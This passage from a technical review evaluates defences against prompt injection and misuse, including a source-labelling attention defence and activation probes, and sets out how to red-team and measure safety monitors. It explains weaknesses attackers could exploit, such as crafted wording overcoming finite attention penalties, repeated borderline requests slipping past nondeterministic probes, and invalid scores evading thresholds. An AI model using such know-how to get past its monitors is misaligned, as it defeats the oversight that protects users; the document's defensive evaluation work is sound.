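Both of these cascades judge content, through activations or text, so an attacker can influence every signal by changing the wording. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection in which the application labels each token by its source before the model processes it. The four labels cover the developer's instructions, the model's own words, permitted content such as the user's messages, and untrusted outside material. Because the application assigns the labels, someone who plants instructions in a web page cannot change their label by rewording them.

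The model then uses the labels in two ways. It adds a learned vector for the source to each token's initial vector, and it changes how tokens draw on one another. In ordinary attention, each earlier token receives a score based on content, and its share of the attention is proportional to the exponential of that score. The modified model adds a number that depends on the two sources:

score = content score + B(source of the reading token, source of the token being read)

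Before the main safety training, B is strongly negative for pairs in which a token from the model or the user attends to untrusted material, and zero for all other pairs. Training then adjusts these values.

Suppose a token can read only two earlier tokens, a trusted one with a content score of 1 and an untrusted one with a score of 3. Without a penalty, the untrusted token gets 88% of the attention. Setting the penalty B to −5 lowers its total score to −2 and its share to 5%. But if an attacker found wording that raised the content score to 7, the share would rise to 73%. The influence of the labelled text therefore still depends partly on its content, even though the label is fixed. Zhang and colleagues describe the design as an architecture-level guarantee, which overstates what a finite penalty can do.

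Their tests on Llama 3 8B included two white-box attacks, which succeeded in the following percentages of cases:

| Model | Optimised suffix | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.71 | 48.44 |
| Similar safety training, without labels | 3.19 | 19.69 |
| Labels and attention penalty | 1.44 | 1.56 |

The paper reports the last figure as 0.87% in its text but 1.56% in its table. With either figure, the labels helped considerably against the trigger but much less against the suffix, where training alone had already removed most of the risk. Each attack used the same piece of text across many examples, so attacks tailored to individual documents might do better.

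Another experiment supports the claim that the attention penalty provides most of the protection. When Zhang and colleagues set the penalty to zero in the trained Llama model, ordinary injections succeeded between 68% and 90% of the time on four datasets, compared with between 17% and 33% for the original model with no defence. Training had apparently made the model depend on the penalty, so an application that labelled hostile text as trusted might leave users worse off than if they had no defence.

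The results also depend on very precise labels. In the training data, and in the test set drawn from the same source, the injected sentences are labelled untrusted and the rest of the document is labelled permitted. A real application would rarely know which sentences in a web page were hostile. It could label the whole page untrusted, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model would then suppress the useful content too. Their test of general usefulness used open-ended instructions, so it does not measure how this loss of useful content would affect a service that answers questions about outside documents.

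### Robustness or gradient masking?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the attacker having "no gradient signal" that can change a token's source. This is correct about the source label, because no wording changes it, whether the attacker searches by following gradients or by guessing. Gradient masking, in contrast, hides a route that an attacker could still find by other means. If the application labels its sources correctly, that part of the defence is robust to anything the text contains.

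An attacker doesn't need to change the label, however, because the finite penalty still lets untrusted text influence the output. The penalty reduces both this influence and the gradient. In the two-token example, the untrusted token's share of attention, p, changes with its content score at the rate p(1 − p). This rate is 0.105 with no penalty and about 0.0003 with a penalty of −10, so a search that follows the gradient might stall. But a content score of 11 would still give the token half of the attention. The small gradient would reflect robustness only if no wording could produce such a score, and would otherwise be gradient masking.

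The experiments don't settle which of these is true. The white-box attacks did better than ordinary injections, which almost never succeeded on the two datasets used to develop those attacks. This suggests that the gradient was of some use in optimising the attacks. But Zhang and colleagues report no adaptive attack that works without gradients, and none developed on an unprotected model and then transferred to the protected one. If either kind beat the white-box attacks, that would suggest gradient masking. Until someone runs such tests, there is better evidence that the label is immutable than that the suppression is strong.

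The design also leaves ordinary jailbreaks to other safeguards, because a user who asks for something harmful is writing in a channel that the model is supposed to obey. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the jailbreak prompts they tested succeeded, but they placed those prompts in the untrusted material, where the model suppresses everything.

Labels of this kind could still complement a probe well, because they are wrong when the application misjudges a source, whereas a probe is wrong when harmful content produces harmless-looking activations. Rewording an injection might lower the probe's score but would not change the label. For sources of mixed trust, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a content detector and suppressing the text more mildly, but they did not test that combination.

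## What an evaluation should test before anyone relies on the defence

Many of the defences described so far did well in their developers' tests but badly in later ones. The checklist that Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 for image classifiers is still a good guide to avoiding such misleading results. They included each item because it would have exposed flaws in several published evaluations. They also warn against following the list mindlessly, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences they knew of did not.

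Most of the items are about the logic of testing and apply equally well to a probe or a steering step. Testers should attack the complete system, judge the defence on each input by the most successful attack, and include attacks that the developer did not use in training, since a defence can overfit to those. Items that limit how far a pixel may change need a different limit, which could be the number of attempts or hours of work for attacks through text, and the length of the shift for attacks that edit activations. Items about gradients are less informative for text because gradient attacks on text are unreliable even without a defence.

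### A written threat model

The developer should first write down the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because nobody can properly test a claim that leaves them out. "The probe is robust" is too vague to disprove. A testable version would be that someone with an ordinary account, who knows the service uses a linear probe and sees which requests it blocks, cannot get useful, unflagged answers to more than one of 20 forbidden questions in 100 hours.

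Knight, Kritz and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that red teams should prioritise clear product safety specifications over abstract ethical principles and imitate what real attackers might do. A specification is especially useful for a probe because it also determines which training examples the developer labels as harmful, and therefore what counts as a miss.

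An attack outside the threat model does not refute the claim made for a defence, but it may show that the claim is too narrow. For example, testing a monitor on a hosted service does not show whether it would protect an open release of the same model, where users can run the model without the monitor.

### Testers at each level of access

Knowledge of the defence and control over the model are separate advantages, so the test plan should vary them separately.

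| What the testers know | What they can change | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | Text | Whether existing attacks already defeat it |
| How it works and which requests it blocks | Text | What a determined user of a hosted service could do |
| The direction, the threshold and every score | Text | How much a leak of the direction would help an attacker |
| Everything | Activations | Whether an attacker can evade the defence and still get a useful answer when wording is no obstacle |
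| Everything | Weights | What users could do after an open release |

The most direct way to measure how much knowing the direction helps an attacker is to test attackers who know it but can only submit text. The studies of steering and training compared earlier did not include this test. The developer could randomly assign testers to two groups with the same time and budget, and give the direction to only one group. If the same people attacked first without the direction and then with it, practice could explain any improvement.

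The informed group can ignore the extra information, so if it does clearly worse than the uninformed group, its attacks were probably poor, and their failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

The testers should also be independent of the developer. Carlini and colleagues say that people who have worked hard on a defence must completely change their frame of mind and try to break it, which is difficult with one's own design. They counted only one paper that set out to re-evaluate earlier defences for every ten that proposed one.

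NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance, recommends choosing testers for their expertise, independence and lack of conflicting incentives. It also suggests comparing their time and resources with those of a real attacker. If the testers have less, the developer can compensate by giving them more access or dividing the task into easier pieces. Developers can also find outside testers through public competitions. NIST worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers to publish results from a large competition on AI agents.

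### Checking that the attacks work

A failed attack is evidence for the defence only if the attack could have succeeded. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the attacker's budget. The rate should never fall as the budget grows, and it should reach 100% when the budget is unlimited.

For a linear probe, testers can calculate part of this curve in advance. Suppose five flagged activations lie 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.1 and 3.0 from the boundary. An attacker who can shift activations directly should evade the probe on two with shifts of up to 1, on three with shifts of up to 2 and on all five with shifts of up to 3. If the measured rates are lower, the attack contains a mistake.

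The rule needs adjusting when success means both evading the monitor and getting a useful answer, because an attacker without limits can do the first without the second. Testers can check the two goals separately, since an unlimited attacker should achieve either one every time when the other is ignored. If both success rates reach 100% but few attacks achieve both goals together, the goals may conflict, or the search for attacks that achieve both may be too weak.

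Testers should also run the same attacks against the undefended model. If the attacks succeed 5% of the time there and 4% with the defence, the defence has prevented almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying any new attack on a deliberately weak defence. If the attack fails there, testing it on a better defence will not reveal much.

Ablating or adding the chosen direction should also change the model's behaviour much more than doing the same with random directions of equal length. Otherwise, the effect may come from disturbing the model in general. The apparent effect of harmfulness steering in Llama 3.1 8B, described earlier, disappeared in this comparison. Similarly, when testers attack a probe, a targeted shift should evade it far more often than random shifts of the same length. If it doesn't, the targeted attack may be faulty.

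### Other layers and refitted probes

When an attack gets past a monitor, the developer needs to find out whether another probe could detect it. Testers can train new probes on successful attacks and similar harmless requests, using other layers and token positions, including the opening of the reply. If one of these probes works, the developer may be able to move the monitor or add a second one. If none does, the developer probably needs a different kind of safeguard.

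This search can easily find a probe that only seems to work. When activations have 4,096 entries, a linear probe can almost always separate 20 attacks from 20 harmless requests perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testers must therefore score each new probe on attacks they did not use to train it. If they try many layers and keep the best, they should also expect its score to be somewhat too high.

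The developer will usually add the successful attacks to the training data and refit the probe. The refitted probe then needs two further tests, one on successful attacks left out of the training data and one against new attacks designed to get past it. Suppose testers found 200 successful attacks, and a probe refitted on 100 of them catches 95 of the other 100. This shows that it has learned to recognise that kind of attack. If new testers then get past the refitted probe on 40 of 100 attempts, the 40% is the better guide to what an adaptive attacker could do. The time needed to find each successful attack is also worth recording, because it should rise from one round to the next if refitting helps.

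*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) shows how testing can improve a defence, in this case a monitor that compares activity across sessions. Testers with full access to the monitor found one weakness that could delay review and another that caused many false alarms. To reduce the false alarms, the researchers changed the monitor to remove duplicates and rank the evidence in its memory by how suspicious it was.

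### Counting joint success

Suppose testers make 100 attempts to obtain forbidden answers while two monitors watch the same attempts.

| Outcome | Attempts | Missed by monitor A | Missed by monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 40 | 0 | 22 |
| The model gives a useless answer | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| The model gives a useful answer | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 30 |

In 100 attempts, the attackers obtain 60 answers, of which 40 are useful. Ten attempts get a useful answer past monitor A and only 2 get one past monitor B, so joint success is 10% for A and 2% for B. Yet A has the higher recall, at 90% compared with 70% for B. Recall makes A look safer than it is because it includes the 60 attempts A caught that gave the attacker nothing useful. It makes B look worse than it is because 28 of B's 30 misses were also attempts that gave the attacker nothing useful. A monitor that reads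 the refusal direction could easily behave like A.

Along with the success rate per attempt, the developer should report the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. If the 100 attempts were five at each of 20 requests, A's ten joint successes could fall on ten different requests or on only two. An attacker who can try five times would then get a useful, unflagged answer to half of the requests or to only a tenth of them.

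These counts also assume that the monitor blocks what it flags. If it only logs requests for later review, the attacker still receives the 30 useful answers that A flagged. The developer should then report how many useful answers the attacker received, how many of them the monitor flagged and how long the review took.

### Setting the threshold on real traffic

A false positive rate that looks small in a test can be unworkable in a large service. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its probe catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The probe then raises 900 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so only about 8% of its alarms are true. Checking every alarm for five minutes would take more than 900 hours of work a day.

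A small test set can't show whether the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. If the probe flags none of 1,000 harmless requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30,000 false alarms a day. If it flags 100 of 100,000, the 95% interval is roughly 0.08% to 0.12%, which is precise enough for planning.

The test requests also have to come from the service itself. In the Gemini tests, the same probe could flag very different shares of ordinary requests and harmless conversations about security, so the number of flagged requests depends on what users ask. A developer can run the probe on recent traffic without blocking anything, as Anthropic did for a month with its probe and classifier, and set the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of requests exceed. The developer doesn't need to label the requests as long as harmful ones are rare. In the example above, even if all 1,000 harmful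 requests were among the top 10,000 scores, 90% of the flagged requests would be harmless.

The threshold should then stay fixed while the adaptive tests run, because changing it would change the problem attackers face. For defences that reject some inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest a curve that shows how each choice of threshold affects harmless cases. This curve helps in choosing a threshold, but the range below 0.1% takes up only a thousandth of an ordinary axis, so the developer should also report recall at the threshold in use. Letting software keep adjusting the threshold to flag 0.1% of traffic would be risky, because an attacker could send many high-scoring requests to push the threshold up and make other attacks easier.

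### Different numbers from the same request

Anyone relying on an evaluation also assumes that the probe will classify an input the same way in service as it did in the test, but small rounding differences can change the classification. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions and therefore the activations.

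*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much batch size and numerical precision affect probes when there is no attacker. The study trained 768 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The table compares the same probe's verdicts on the same example in two runs.

| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | When the generated text matched | When it differed | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
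|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | – | – | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

Probes that read the prompt were very stable, while those that read the reply changed their verdicts more often, mainly because the reply had changed. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the rest of the text. In bfloat16, a common low-precision format, changing only the batch size made the two runs' replies differ by the 20th token in 25% of cases. In a more precise 32-bit format, the same change altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

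Most of these changes did not affect accuracy because they cancelled out. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. A developer who wants to know whether the deployed probe behaves like the tested one should therefore compare the two probes' verdicts one by one.

These figures may be too low for safety monitors. Khatri's probes judged the sentiment of film reviews and detected spam, and the batches contained at most 16 requests. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they run at low false positive rates on harder examples. An attacker could also exploit the variation by sending a borderline request repeatedly. If each try independently has a 10% chance of getting through, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 tries will succeed. Testers should run each borderline attempt several times and count it as successful if any run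 gets through.

Gemma's activations were too large for a 16-bit format, and every activation at the three deeper layers became an invalid value. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, an invalid value never counts as greater than a threshold, so a monitor that flags only scores above its threshold would let every request through. The developer should check that invalid scores raise an alarm.

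### When to test again

A probe needs retesting whenever the model's weights change, even if the update had nothing to do with safety. The experiments on distilled models showed that a probe can rank requests as well as before while its old threshold produces many more false alarms. Changes that leave the weights alone call for narrower tests.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning | Everything, starting with the threshold and the effect of the direction |
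| New formatting or fixed text around the user's message | Recall and false alarms, especially for probes that read those tokens |
| New batch size or precision | One-by-one comparison of verdicts, especially for probes that read the reply |
| New kinds of users or tasks | False alarms on the new traffic, then recall at the new threshold |
| A refitted probe, a leaked direction or a newly published attack | Adaptive attacks |

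A full adaptive test after every small update may be impractical, so the developer could keep the successful attacks from earlier rounds and run them first. If any of them works again, the update has reopened a known weakness. The updated defence might also have new weaknesses that these attacks miss, so a major update also needs new attacks.

### What official bodies ask for

Official guidance on safeguards in general supports much of this plan. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. The evidence can include red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks, and UK AISI wants third parties to gather or assess it.

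NIST's draft, which covers the attacks in more detail, advises developers to check that safeguards work before relying on them, and to test the model with safeguards, without them and as part of a larger system. It also suggests finding the lowest level of access at which testers succeed, and leaving a safety margin for what attackers may learn later. In separate work on hijacked AI agents, NIST says evaluations must be adaptive, because a system that resists earlier attacks may have weaknesses of its own.

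The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) puts more emphasis on timing. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Those that sign agree to fully assess systemic risks before putting a model on the market, and to review their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, their safeguards have become materially less effective. The code also requires lighter evaluations throughout the model's life. These matter for a probe whose model changes every few months, because a yearly review alone would be too infrequent.

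Developers still have to turn test results into a judgement about risk. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an example in which red teams estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and a model then estimates how much that effort would deter real misuse. Because it is hard to evaluate all the safeguards at once, the example tests components separately and combines the results.

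It is hard to predict from separate tests of each safeguard how long an attacker would need to defeat them all. Suppose it takes ten hours to find a phrasing that defeats refusal and ten hours to find one that evades the probe. If the same phrasing does both, the whole attack takes ten hours. If changes that help against one safeguard make the other harder to defeat, the attack could take far more than twenty. The developer therefore needs at least some tests of the complete system.

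### What each result supports

The tests answer different questions, so a developer should match each public claim to the test behind it.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The defence stops a fixed collection of known attacks | It stops attacks that resemble the collection |
| Informed testers fail to defeat it through text | People with this much skill, time and knowledge did not find a way through |
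| Testers who know the direction do no better than those who don't | A leak of the direction would probably not help similar attackers much |
| Testers defeat it by editing activations | Activations that defeat it exist, though perhaps no wording produces them |
| Testers fail to defeat it by editing activations | They found no successful edit of the kinds and sizes they tried |
| Random directions have much less effect | The effect depends on the chosen direction and does not come from general disturbance |
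| The false positive rate on real traffic is acceptable | Reviewers can expect about this many false alarms while traffic stays similar |
| Verdicts agree between the test and live systems | The test results apply to the system that users reach |

If testers make 300 independent attempts without a joint success, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that attempts like theirs succeed less than about 1% of the time. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who deliberately searches for one may find it.
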